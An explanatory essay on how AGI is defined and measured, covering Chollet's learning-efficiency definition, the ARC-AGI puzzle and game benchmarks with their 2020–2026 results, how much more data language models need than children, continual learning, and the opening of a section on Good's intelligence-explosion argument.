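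Suppose there are 1,000 equally valuable kinds of task. One system can learn 10 of them, with a ratio of 2 on each, while another can learn all 1,000 with a ratio of 0.5. If each system's average covers only the tasks it can learn, the first scores 2 and the second 0.5. If the average covers all 1,000 tasks, the first system's score falls to 20/1,000, or 0.02, while the second's stays at 0.5. Chollet avoids the first kind of average by insisting that comparisons use a shared scope. But then much of the difference in scores comes from generality, meaning how many tasks each system can learn, rather than from how efficiently it learns them.

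*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one way intelligence shows itself. That seems right. Efficiency is better treated as a third scale alongside generality and performance than as a replacement for either. Those two scales describe what a machine can do now, while efficiency helps predict how it will cope with something new.

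Chollet writes that his definition of intelligence is not the "one true" definition and that he does not expect broad agreement on it. He wanted it to guide research towards more flexible machines. Because he claims no more than this, it is hard to accuse him of misunderstanding the word "intelligence", but a low score on his measure would show only that a machine learns inefficiently, not that it isn't AGI. ARC Prize's definition of AGI goes further and requires human-level efficiency.

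### Measuring what the learner already knew

In theory, priors and experience can be measured in the same unit, the share of a solution that each provides. As with universal intelligence, though, nobody can calculate these amounts exactly, and the results depend on the choice of programming language. For example, nobody has the numbers needed to add a child's inherited knowledge to ten hours of driving lessons and compare the total with a machine's training data.

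Chollet concedes that fully measuring a system's priors, the knowledge it starts with, would generally be impractical. He recommends comparing only systems that have similar priors and can learn the same tasks, and counting how much experience each needs to reach a fixed level of skill. This works well for two programs of similar design but badly for a language model and a person, which is the comparison that matters most for AGI. He also advises against using such a test on machines with more built-in knowledge than people have, which, read literally, could exclude every large language model.

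His solution is to choose tasks for which the extra knowledge should be useless, such as abstract puzzles that need only the four kinds of early knowledge. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that this could tie the definition too closely to one class of puzzle, so that a test measures skill at those puzzles instead of general intelligence. It also says the definition doesn't make clear whether it is enough to learn tasks set by someone else. The first criticism applies more to the tests than to the formula, which doesn't mention puzzles, but if people can apply the definition only through puzzles, it will have the same limits as the puzzles.

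Prior knowledge is also hard to separate from the ability to learn, because some of it makes learning easier. Chollet distinguishes knowledge about the world, which a fair test has to control for, from built-in learning strategies, which he says are part of intelligence. He admits that the boundary is subjective. His example is the human sense of direction, which could count as either.

This boundary matters much more for language models. Training on trillions of tokens gives a model both facts and the ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. If the learner is the training algorithm, all the relevant text counts as experience, but if the learner is the finished model, experience begins with the prompt, and earlier training counts only to the extent that it gave the model part of the solution. The same model could look like a very slow learner under the first description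 and a very fast one under the second. ARC Prize starts counting when the model makes its first move in an unfamiliar game, so its finding that GPT-6 Astra learned with fewer moves than people is about the finished model.

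## What have the ARC tests of learning from few examples shown?

Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula exactly, so when he published it in 2019 he included a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI. Each puzzle has its own hidden rule, which the solver has to work out from a few solved examples. ARC Prize has since added two harder versions. Machines did badly on each version at first, but they reached high scores after about five years on the first, a year on the second and less than six months on the third.

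### How a puzzle works

An ARC puzzle gives the solver two to five pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the second grid is the output that the puzzle's hidden rule produces from the first. The solver then gets a new input grid and has to draw its output. Grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. *DiARC* (2026), a paper on training models for these puzzles, explains that solvers may submit two answers for each new input, and that one of them must match the correct grid in every cell.

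*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) describes an easy puzzle in which every grid is three cells by three. Each input row has one grey cell, whose position determines the colour of that row in the output. For example, a grey cell on the left might make its row red, one in the middle yellow and one on the right green.

| Row | Example input | Example output | New input | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
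| Top | Grey on the right | All green | Grey on the left | All red |
| Middle | Grey in the middle | All yellow | Grey on the right | All green |
| Bottom | Grey on the left | All red | Grey in the middle | All yellow |

This one example also fits another rule, that the top row is always green, the middle row yellow and the bottom row red. A second example with the grey cells in other places rules that out. More complicated rules will still fit, so the solver has to prefer the simplest, as with number sequences in an IQ test.

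The puzzles are supposed to require only the early knowledge on Chollet's list, such as objects, counting and basic geometry, so training on internet text should give a machine little advantage. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the list is incomplete, because several puzzles also require logical operations such as "and", "or" and "not".

### Version 1: five years of low scores

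The first version has 400 training puzzles and 400 for public testing, plus hidden ones for official scores. The human baseline came from only two people, who scored 97% and 98% on the hidden puzzles, according to ARC Prize's technical report on its 2024 contest. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average, but in a later study of ordinary people, 374 of the 400 training puzzles received at least one wrong answer.

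In the first public contest, in 2020, the best of 913 teams solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. Language models did worse. By ARC Prize's count, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, although GPT-4o was far better than GPT-3 at almost everything else. Specialised systems improved faster. ARC Prize (2024) reported that the best contest score rose from 33% to 55.5% in 2024.

In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, solved 75.7% of a hidden set of puzzles at about $20 each. With 172 times as much computation, it solved 87.5%, producing about 57 million tokens per puzzle, which would cost about $3,400 at the same price per token. ARC Prize later raised its estimate to around $30,000 per puzzle. OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public puzzles. By spring 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 98%, and version 1 of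 the test could no longer separate the best models.

### Version 2: longer chains of rules

Version 2, released in March 2025, kept the coloured grids but made the rules harder, for example by requiring several steps in the right order. People need about 300 seconds per puzzle, ten times as long as before. ARC Prize tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people and kept only those puzzles that at least two of them solved. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) lists 1,000 training puzzles and three test sets of 120, one public and two hidden.

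Contest entries must run offline, for at most 12 hours on four modest graphics processors. Under similar limits, a team from Nvidia won the 2025 contest with a score of 24% at $0.20 a puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on that contest. Commercial models, which don't face the same limits, had reached 84.6% by spring 2026. Contest entries passed that score in December, when Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Four teams passed the foundation's 85% target.

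### Version 3: games without instructions

In March 2026 ARC Prize replaced the puzzles with games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report, describes 135 games, of which 25 are public and the rest are in two hidden sets of 55. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and must work out what the keys do and how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go".

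Version 3 scores a machine by how many moves it needs, so the score takes into account the experience the machine gathers during a game. If the human baseline for a level is *h* moves and the machine takes *a*, it scores (*h*/*a*)². When the baseline is 10 moves, a machine that takes 20 gets 25% and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and the total can't exceed 100%. Only moves in the game count, so the time a machine spends reasoning between them doesn't affect its score.

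ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* covers 458 members of the public. Most games had about ten players. The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, by which it means only that at least two people finished each one. People finished the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones, in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among people who completed it, so it excludes those who didn't. At launch, ARC Prize used an even stricter baseline, the second-best player's move count.

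The scores below are for the hidden games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. The first two scores come from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues. The scores for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize, and the rest come from Faisal.

| Model | Reported | Standard setup | Developer's setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March 2026 | 0.51% | – |
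| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.78% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write between moves. In the other setup, software from the model's developer also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued in July that the standard setup understated what its models could do. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the standard setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

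People kept their memories between moves, so the developer's setup is the fairer comparison with them. ARC Prize now reports results from both setups. It uses the standard setup to compare companies on equal terms, and believes a future AGI should be able to win under that setup too.

With its reasoning kept, Astra needed an average of 51.7% fewer moves per level than the human baseline. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected that a machine might finish the games but need many more moves than a person. The run that scored 99.9% was still expensive, at $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished.

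### How systems raised their scores

The winning program in the 2020 contest searched through combinations of hand-written operations until it found one that turned every example input into the right output, then applied that combination to the new input. This method needs no extra puzzles, because it can check each candidate against the solved examples. But the number of candidates grows very quickly with the number of steps. With 100 operations to choose from, there are 10,000 two-step combinations and 100 million four-step ones.

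Pure search has become much cheaper. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a system with no neural network that solves 13.33% of version 2's public test puzzles for $0.000035 each.

A language model can guide the search by suggesting plausible programs. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes a 2024 system in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote programs, tried them on the examples and revised the most successful ones. It scored 53.6% on version 1 at about $29 a puzzle. A 2025 successor used Grok 4 and wrote the rules in plain language instead of programs, which raised the score to 79.6% and cut the cost to $8.42 a puzzle.

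Another method, test-time training, adjusts a model's weights on each puzzle's own examples. The system can hide one example's output and train to predict it from the others, then rotate or recolour the grids to make more training examples. A system using this method scored 53.5% on version 1 in the 2024 contest. The Nvidia team that won in 2025 combined test-time training with training on large numbers of artificial puzzles.

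Except for training on artificial puzzles, these methods give the system little new information and instead use more computation, as o3 did by reasoning for longer. They can therefore count as efficient learning under Chollet's formula, which ignores how much computation a system uses, but under Bach's standard o3's 57 million tokens would count against it. Training on millions of similar puzzles gives the system the experience that the test was supposed to withhold, so it may have little left to learn when it sees the hidden puzzles.

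ARC Prize suspects that this happened with leading models, perhaps by accident. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, points out that a developer can repeatedly have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. The report also describes a test in which Gemini 3 received puzzles as numbers, without being told which colour each number stood for. Its reasoning still used ARC-AGI's colour code correctly, which is good evidence that its training included ARC-AGI data but doesn't show how much that contributed to its score.

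The clearest cases of learning from little data are small models that start with no training on text. Vakde trained one from scratch in an hour and a half (*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*), using only the public puzzles with the test answers hidden. It scored 44% on version 1 but only 7% on version 2. CompressARC, which won a prize from ARC Prize in 2025, learns only from the puzzle it is trying to solve and scores about 20% on version 1. By late 2026 a model trained from scratch had reached 35.69% on version 2, still far below the winning score of 91.25%.

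The highest scores therefore come from systems that start with a lot of knowledge. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on an open language model with 176 billion weights. In the games, it tries a few moves at a time and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the ideas it has ruled out. It never trains on the test games, so everything it learns about a game is in its prompt or its files. It scored 75.56% on version 3's public leaderboard. As with Astra, that score measures only how well the finished system learns.

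### What a high score proves

The results show that systems built on language models can cope with some tasks unlike those in their training. Version 3's hidden games differ from the public ones by design, and Astra worked out their rules in fewer moves than most of the people who completed the same levels. Critics argue about how far that ability extends.

Beger and colleagues tested whether a model that solves a puzzle can also use the puzzle's rule in other ways. For each puzzle, five leading models from early 2026 had to write the rule as a program, recognise grids that followed it, invent a new example, repair a faulty one and work backwards from an output to an input. The models solved 63–89% of version 1's training puzzles in the usual format, but passed all five extra tests on only 21–58% of them. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five tests on 1–8%.

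Part of this drop is to be expected, since a model with a 90% chance of passing each of five unrelated tests would pass all five only 59% of the time. The researchers also ran most models at low reasoning settings and had no human scores for the extra tests, so people might do worse on them than one would guess. A more telling result is that when a model wrote a correct program for the rule but failed another test, its wrong answer contradicted its own program about four times in five. A person who could state a rule that precisely would probably not break it so often.

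Another complaint is that the tests favour those who can see the grid, since a language model may receive it as a long list of numbers. The format matters for comparisons with people, but some evidence suggests that it wasn't what held models back on version 3. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with software that researchers had designed with a few of the public games in mind, so it could evidently read the grid. In a different game, it scored 0% with or without the software. ARC Prize concludes that such software can add human insight about particular games without making the model more general.

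Constantin (2026) makes a similar complaint about Astra's 99.9% score in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. A harness is the software around a model. The complaint overstates the harness's role. The harness preserved Astra's reasoning and shortened its history, and ARC Prize describes nothing in it that would tell the model how to play. A score that depends on memory should still be credited to the system as a whole, but not to the model alone.

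The charge that developers adapt to each version is better supported. The Decoder described the high scores on earlier versions as another result of relentless optimisation, and ARC Prize's own account of training on similar puzzles supports that view. High scores on versions 1 and 2 are so weaker evidence of general learning than they first seemed. Version 3 has a much larger share of hidden games, which makes adapting to it harder, but developers could still train models on invented games of the same type.

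Critics also say that the goal moves after each success, and ARC Prize doesn't deny it. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the gap between machines and people "definitionally a moving target" that needs new tests as machines improve. When o3 did well in 2024, Chollet wrote that ARC-AGI was "not an acid test for AGI". When Astra nearly completed version 3, ARC Prize repeated its statement from the launch that a top score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and added that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) agreed that the result was impressive but not proof of AGI, and expected Astra to struggle with open-ended tasks.

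This position is consistent. If AGI means learning any skill as efficiently as people do, then failing at games that untrained people can learn is evidence that a machine lacks it, while success at those games leaves many other skills untested. But the foundation was less careful when machines were still failing the tests. It presented its human results for version 3 as "the receipt" for its statement that AGI did not yet exist, and within six months those results no longer supported the statement.

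ARC Prize plans to release version 4 in early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will test whether machines can come up with new ideas. The earlier versions were persuasive because untrained people could do tasks that machines could not. If most people can't pass a test of invention either, a machine that fails it may still be as capable as an ordinary person.

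## How much more data do language models need than people?

A child hears and reads roughly 100 million words by early adolescence. Developers now train large open language models on 15 to 36 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as much. People often cite this ratio as evidence that language models lack the quick learning that Chollet and Sutskever associate with intelligence, but it compares rough totals of how much data each learner received, not how much each needed.

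### Counting the words

The figure for children comes from the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest to train language models on about as much text as a child takes in. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate of 2–7 million words a year, including speech the child only overhears. Over twelve years, that comes to 24–84 million words, which the paper rounds up to 100 million.

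Recordings give a similar total. *Growing Up in a Digital World* reports that 84 two-year-olds heard an average of 17,267 adult words a day, or about 6.3 million a year. Counts ranged from 4,228 to 34,418 words a day, an eightfold difference.

The range is even wider for adults, because some people read a lot. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that a 20-year-old who reads two or three books a week may have taken in 400 million words, while a 20-year-old who grew up with little conversation and no books may have heard only 30 million. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) uses a figure of 350 million words for a typical college-age person.

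Many companies keep the size of their training sets secret, so the table mostly covers open models. The figure for GPT-3 comes from Frank, and those for Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 come from *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025). The other two come from the developers' own reports, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The conversion assumes 1.3 tokens per word, as in *Reading Without a Reader* (2026).

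| Model | Training tokens | Approximate words | Multiple of 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.5 trillion | 0.4 trillion | 3,800 |
| Llama 3.1 | 15 trillion | 11.5 trillion | 115,000 |
| Qwen2.5 | 18 trillion | 13.8 trillion | 138,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 25.4 trillion | 254,000 |
| Qwen3 | 36 trillion | 27.7 trillion | 277,000 |

By Frank's figures for 20-year-olds, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training data would be about 63,000 times the language input of the keen reader and 850,000 times that of the person who heard the least. Popular versions of the comparison convert it into years, and the results depend heavily on the model. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) assumes that a child hears 30,000 words a day and counts each token as a word, so GPT-2's training data would take 730 years to hear. *Brains over Bots*, from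 the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, gives 92,000 years for ChatGPT. At 30,000 words a day, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training data would take about three million years.

The conversion from tokens to words is rough, especially for computer code and for languages other than English. Developers also split text into tokens differently. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens, but Motif's software merges common phrases into single tokens. The same text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens under the other systems its developers compared.

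A more serious problem is that a training total shows how much text a company chose to use rather than how much the model needed. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites a well-known recipe of 20 tokens per weight for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computation. Developers often go far beyond it because a small model with extra training is cheaper to run than a large one. By the figures in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the open model Olmo 7B was trained on about 870 tokens for each of its 7 billion weights.

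The total training text also teaches a model far more than a child learns. Qwen3's, for example, covers 119 languages and dialects. It would be fairer to ask how much text a model needs to match a child at one particular skill. *Reading Without a Reader* does this for grammar, testing whether a model can choose a correct sentence over a nearly identical faulty one. After about 300 billion tokens, two small models chose correctly 74% and 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That amount of text is about 2,300 times a child's supply of words, a gap about a hundredth the size of the gap between the totals.

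### Children learn faster as they go

Averages also hide that children need to hear a new word fewer times to learn it as they get older. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) gives these examples, measures the change, and looks for the same pattern in language models.

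Frank used parents' repeated reports of which words their children said, covering 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In the statistical model that fitted best, a child's odds of saying a given word rise in proportion to age raised to a power, κ. If every hour of speech counted equally, κ would be 1, and the odds would rise by 10% between 20 and 22 months. Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. With a κ of 11, the same two months multiply the odds by 1.1¹¹, or about 2.9.

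For comparison, Frank trained versions of GPT-2 on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about what a three-year-old has heard. The models' κ values clustered around 1, so they got no better at learning words as their vocabularies grew. Children may speed up because their memory and hearing mature, or because the words they already know help them work out new ones.

The children's result depends on parents' reports of what children say, so some of the rise may come from children becoming better at speaking, as Frank acknowledges. The result for machines covers only small models of an old design. Still, it suggests that the data gap widens with age, at least for words, because a model learns proportionally no more from its tenth million words than from its first million.

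### How many times a model has to see a fact

A person can learn from one newspaper article that a minister has resigned, and still know it a week later. A language model can memorise a passage after seeing it once, but not reliably, and several experiments show that a model can recite a passage without knowing what it states.

For *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained small models on biographies of between 10,000 and 10 million invented people, whom no model could have read about before. The models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per weight after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100 exposures.

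The experiment measured how many exposures it took to fill a model close to its capacity, so a model doesn't necessarily need 1,000 exposures to learn a single fact. One pass through the training text can also include many exposures to the same fact. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that one pass through Wikipedia might present the capital of the United States 1,000 times. A fact that appears only on one obscure web page doesn't get that repetition.

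Variety in wording matters as well as the count. In an earlier experiment in the same series, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught them to answer questions about half of those people, and tested them on the other half. When each person had a single biography, the models could reproduce the text but answered few of the questions. When each person had several biographies with different wording and sentence order, the models answered nearly all of the questions.

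Berglund, Tong and colleagues found a related weakness in 2023, which they named the reversal curse. They trained models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models were no more likely to give the right name than a random one. GPT-4 showed something similar with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. Models could easily reverse a statement when it was in the prompt, but training on the statement had not stored it in a form that worked in both directions.

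Developers can get around this by rewriting a document many times. In *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (2024), Yang, Band and colleagues tried to teach a small open model, Llama 3 8B, the contents of 265 articles and books, about 1.3 million tokens. Without access to the documents, the model answered 39% of multiple-choice questions about them correctly, and further training on the documents themselves didn't help. The researchers then had GPT-4 pick out the people, places and ideas in each document and write new passages about how they connect. After training on 455 million tokens of these passages, the model scored 56%.

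A small library was therefore enough, but only after another model had expanded each page into about 350 pages. This is learning from few documents only if one counts the sources rather than the text the model processed. Chollet's formula would count at least some of the rewrites as experience, because it includes every repeated lesson that a learner needs.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated the capacity of GPT-style models at 3.6 bits per weight, nearly twice Allen-Zhu and Li's figure. They found that a model memorises until it is full and then begins to generalise, while its memory for particular passages declines. If that estimate held for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, its 1.6 trillion weights could store about 720 gigabytes. Its training text, at roughly four bytes per token, comes to more than 130,000 gigabytes. A model that can't store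 all its training text has to find patterns in it, so a huge training set may be valuable partly because it is too big to memorise.

Models still need many weights to memorise facts that follow no pattern. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising everything in Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take a model with about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data. Researchers have also begun to treat rewriting as a standard way to get more training out of limited text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) estimates how much a developer can gain by repeating or paraphrasing a fixed collection of text, though only for small and medium-sized models.

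### Training on a child's supply of words

The BabyLM Challenge tests how much a model can learn from 100 million words, or from 10 million in a harder version. In the first contest, in 2023, slightly more than half of the text was transcribed or scripted speech. Film and television subtitles alone made up nearly a third of the text, and speech to children only 5%, because transcripts of it are scarce.

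The best entries of 2023 beat Llama 2, which was trained on trillions of words, on the contest's tests of grammar and language understanding. Many teams tried to imitate childhood by training their models on simple text before harder text, but this rarely helped. That is evidence against the idea that children learn quickly only because adults speak to them simply at first.

*The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* reports that even the most impressive entries in the BabyLM contest couldn't produce and understand basic questions, which children can do by the age of two. It also points out that the contest limited how much text a team could use but not how many times a model could reread it. By 2025 the organisers had set a limit of ten passes through the text. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that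 the model that won the language tasks with 10 million words that year learns by filling in hidden words, and that the choice of hidden words changes as training proceeds. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track for 2026, for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese.

These contests have greatly narrowed the gap in grammar. According to *A pipeline for stochastic and controlled generation of realistic language input*, the best small models now come close to human grammatical ability when trained on a comparable number of words. But a child who has heard that many words can also learn a new board game from a short explanation. Frank wrote in 2023 that models trained on human-sized amounts of text could not learn a task from a prompt in this way, and in 2026 that this ability still typically required vastly more data than children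 receive.

Kim and colleagues note that the amount of text on the web grows by about 3% a year while the computation companies use for training quadruples, so text will become the scarcer resource. They asked how good a model they could build with unlimited computation but only 200 million tokens of text, or about 150 million words.

Rereading the text helps at first, but a model that rereads it too often learns the quirks of that text and gets worse at predicting anything else. The researchers delayed this by using about 30 times the usual amount of weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero during training and so makes the model less likely to rely on those quirks. They then trained several models on the same text from different random starting points and averaged their predictions, a technique called ensembling. In the table below, lower loss means better predictions, and efficiency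 is how many times more data the standard method would need for the same result.

| Method | Lowest loss (estimated limit for the last two) | Efficiency at that limit | Efficiency of the best model actually trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 | 2.09 |
| Weight decay and ensembling | 3.17 | 5.17 | 3.75 |

The measured gain of 3.75 came from five models with 1.4 billion weights each. The often-quoted figure of 5.17 is an extrapolation to infinitely many models of infinite size. A single small model trained partly on an ensemble's output kept 83% of the improvement, so the final system doesn't have to be unwieldy.

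Kim and colleagues reported a much larger gain of 17.5 times when they gave an existing model extra training in mathematics. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on all 73 billion tokens available. Some of this gain came from better settings rather than the new method. With 4 billion tokens, updating the weights after smaller batches of text raised a single model's score from 30.6% to 34.5%, so a better-tuned model might also have scored higher with the full 73 billion.

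Others have since confirmed that ensembles help. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) describes "slowrun", a benchmark that allows only 100 million tokens but almost unlimited computation. Its official solution, according to *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026), is an ensemble compressed into a single model. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) found that averaging several models' predictions reduces the harm from training repeatedly on the same data and can work better than using one larger model.

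Kim and colleagues tested only up to 1.6 billion tokens, so nobody knows whether the fivefold gain would hold for the largest models. Even if it did, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would still need more than 6 trillion tokens, or about 49,000 times a child's supply. Their work shows that current models use more data than necessary because developers have had little reason to use less, but this explains only a small part of the gap.

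### What evolution and the senses supply

The comparison includes only the data a child receives after birth, but evolution has been shaping brains for hundreds of millions of years. Frank suggests that infants may inherit some of the early knowledge on Chollet's list, or that the structure of their brains may help them learn it quickly. Tenenbaum, who had wanted machines to start with such knowledge, says in MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI* that today's AI can "start very dumb and become very smart", while people are "intelligent from the start".

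On this view, pretraining (the long first stage of training, on general text) does for a model what evolution did for a child. The counterpart of a child's education is then what the finished model learns from its prompt, so the 100,000-fold gap compares two different things.

The analogy between pretraining and evolution is only partly right. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes, and much of that has nothing to do with the brain. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights take up about 800 gigabytes even at four bits each. Evolution also could not have included the rules of chess or the capital of France. Pretraining supplies both general abilities and an enormous number of facts, while a child has to learn the facts after birth.

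But a few inherited assumptions can greatly reduce how much a person has to learn, so evolution may explain much of why children need so little data to grasp how the world works. Evolution is less able to explain why an adult can remember a new fact from one article, unless people inherited a better way of storing facts.

Children also see, touch and act, which a count of words leaves out. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the two optic nerves carry roughly 2 million bytes a second. That comes to 16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000, or about 10¹⁴ bytes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens, at four bytes each, are about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ bytes. By this measure, the child and the model have received about the same amount of data.

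LeCun's estimate usefully corrects the idea that children learn from almost nothing, but bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Visual data is far more repetitive than text, because one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next. Most of what a child sees also can't teach it anything about grammar or history. Children born blind miss nearly all the data in LeCun's estimate, yet they learn to speak and reason, so the volume of visual data can't be the main explanation for how children learn these skills. The senses may still matter, since blind children have touch, hearing and movement.

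Combining sight with speech lets a machine learn some words from little data. In an experiment covered by Scientific American, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a neural network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera worn by one young child. Given a word and four pictures, the network chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The words were mostly names of common objects, which are the easiest to learn by looking.

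Conversation may matter more than the amount of any kind of data. The two-year-olds in *Growing Up in a Digital World* averaged 829 exchanges a day. A child who misunderstands can ask or be corrected, while a model in pretraining can't question the text. Frank suggests that later training on people's feedback, which is closer to a conversation, may explain much of the success of products such as ChatGPT.

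### Learning from the prompt, and keeping it

A trained model can learn a surprising amount from very little material if that material is in its prompt, as the reversed statements and Astra's games show. If the learner is the finished model, as in ARC Prize's tests, the size of its training set shows how much data was used to build it, not how well it learns.

The main objection is that the model normally loses what it learned when the conversation ends. A person who reads an article can use it immediately and also remember it later. A language model can immediately use an article in its prompt, but it may need to train on hundreds of rewritten copies to keep the contents in its weights, as Llama 3 8B did. No common method yet stores information in the weights as quickly as a model can learn it from the prompt, which is why GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage in the test by Hendrycks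 and colleagues.

Longer prompts postpone the problem. DeepSeek-V4 accepts a million tokens at once, or about 770,000 words, roughly what a two-year-old hears in six weeks. A prompt of that length is enough for many office tasks but not for a year in a job. Saved notes can also help, but only if the model finds the right one and recognises that it applies.

The alternative is to keep training the model while people use it. The classic problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new overwrites weights that older skills depended on. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of research from 2020 to early 2026, sorts the methods by whether new knowledge interferes with old knowledge, is kept separate from it, or is merged with it. Keeping the two separate protects old skills but gives up some of the benefit of learning, since people often understand something new by connecting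 it to what they already know.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) argues that researchers have focused too much on preventing forgetting and managing prompts, and should aim for models that become more competent as the world changes. It compares methods when new subjects arrive, when facts change after training, and when an agent builds up experience over many tasks. Compressing old material to fit more in the prompt saved computation but did little to help models learn new tasks. Reinforcement learning during use, which adjusts the weights based on how well each attempt went, adapted best to changed facts but was vulnerable to misleading feedback. No method was best at everything, so "continual learning" may be several abilities that will improve at different rates.

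Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks the remaining obstacles are smaller than this suggests. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with an algorithm called continual backprop, and argues that language models represent only about a quarter of intelligence. He and Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab, a company that aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, so they have a commercial interest in being right. DeepSeek-V4's developers are more cautious. They hope longer prompts will help researchers explore online learning, in which a model keeps learning during use, but they call it a "future" paradigm.

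## What would count as superintelligence, and is the idea coherent?

If a machine could keep what it learned, one of its clearest remaining differences from people would disappear. That might settle some arguments about AGI, but a superintelligence has to do much more than match a person. Most researchers' definitions of superintelligence go back to I. J. Good or Nick Bostrom, although some companies and the US government use the word more loosely.

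### Good's intelligence explosion

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, compared his ultraintelligent machine with people one at a time, however clever they were. He built an argument on this definition:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. The machine could therefore design even better machines.
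4. This would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

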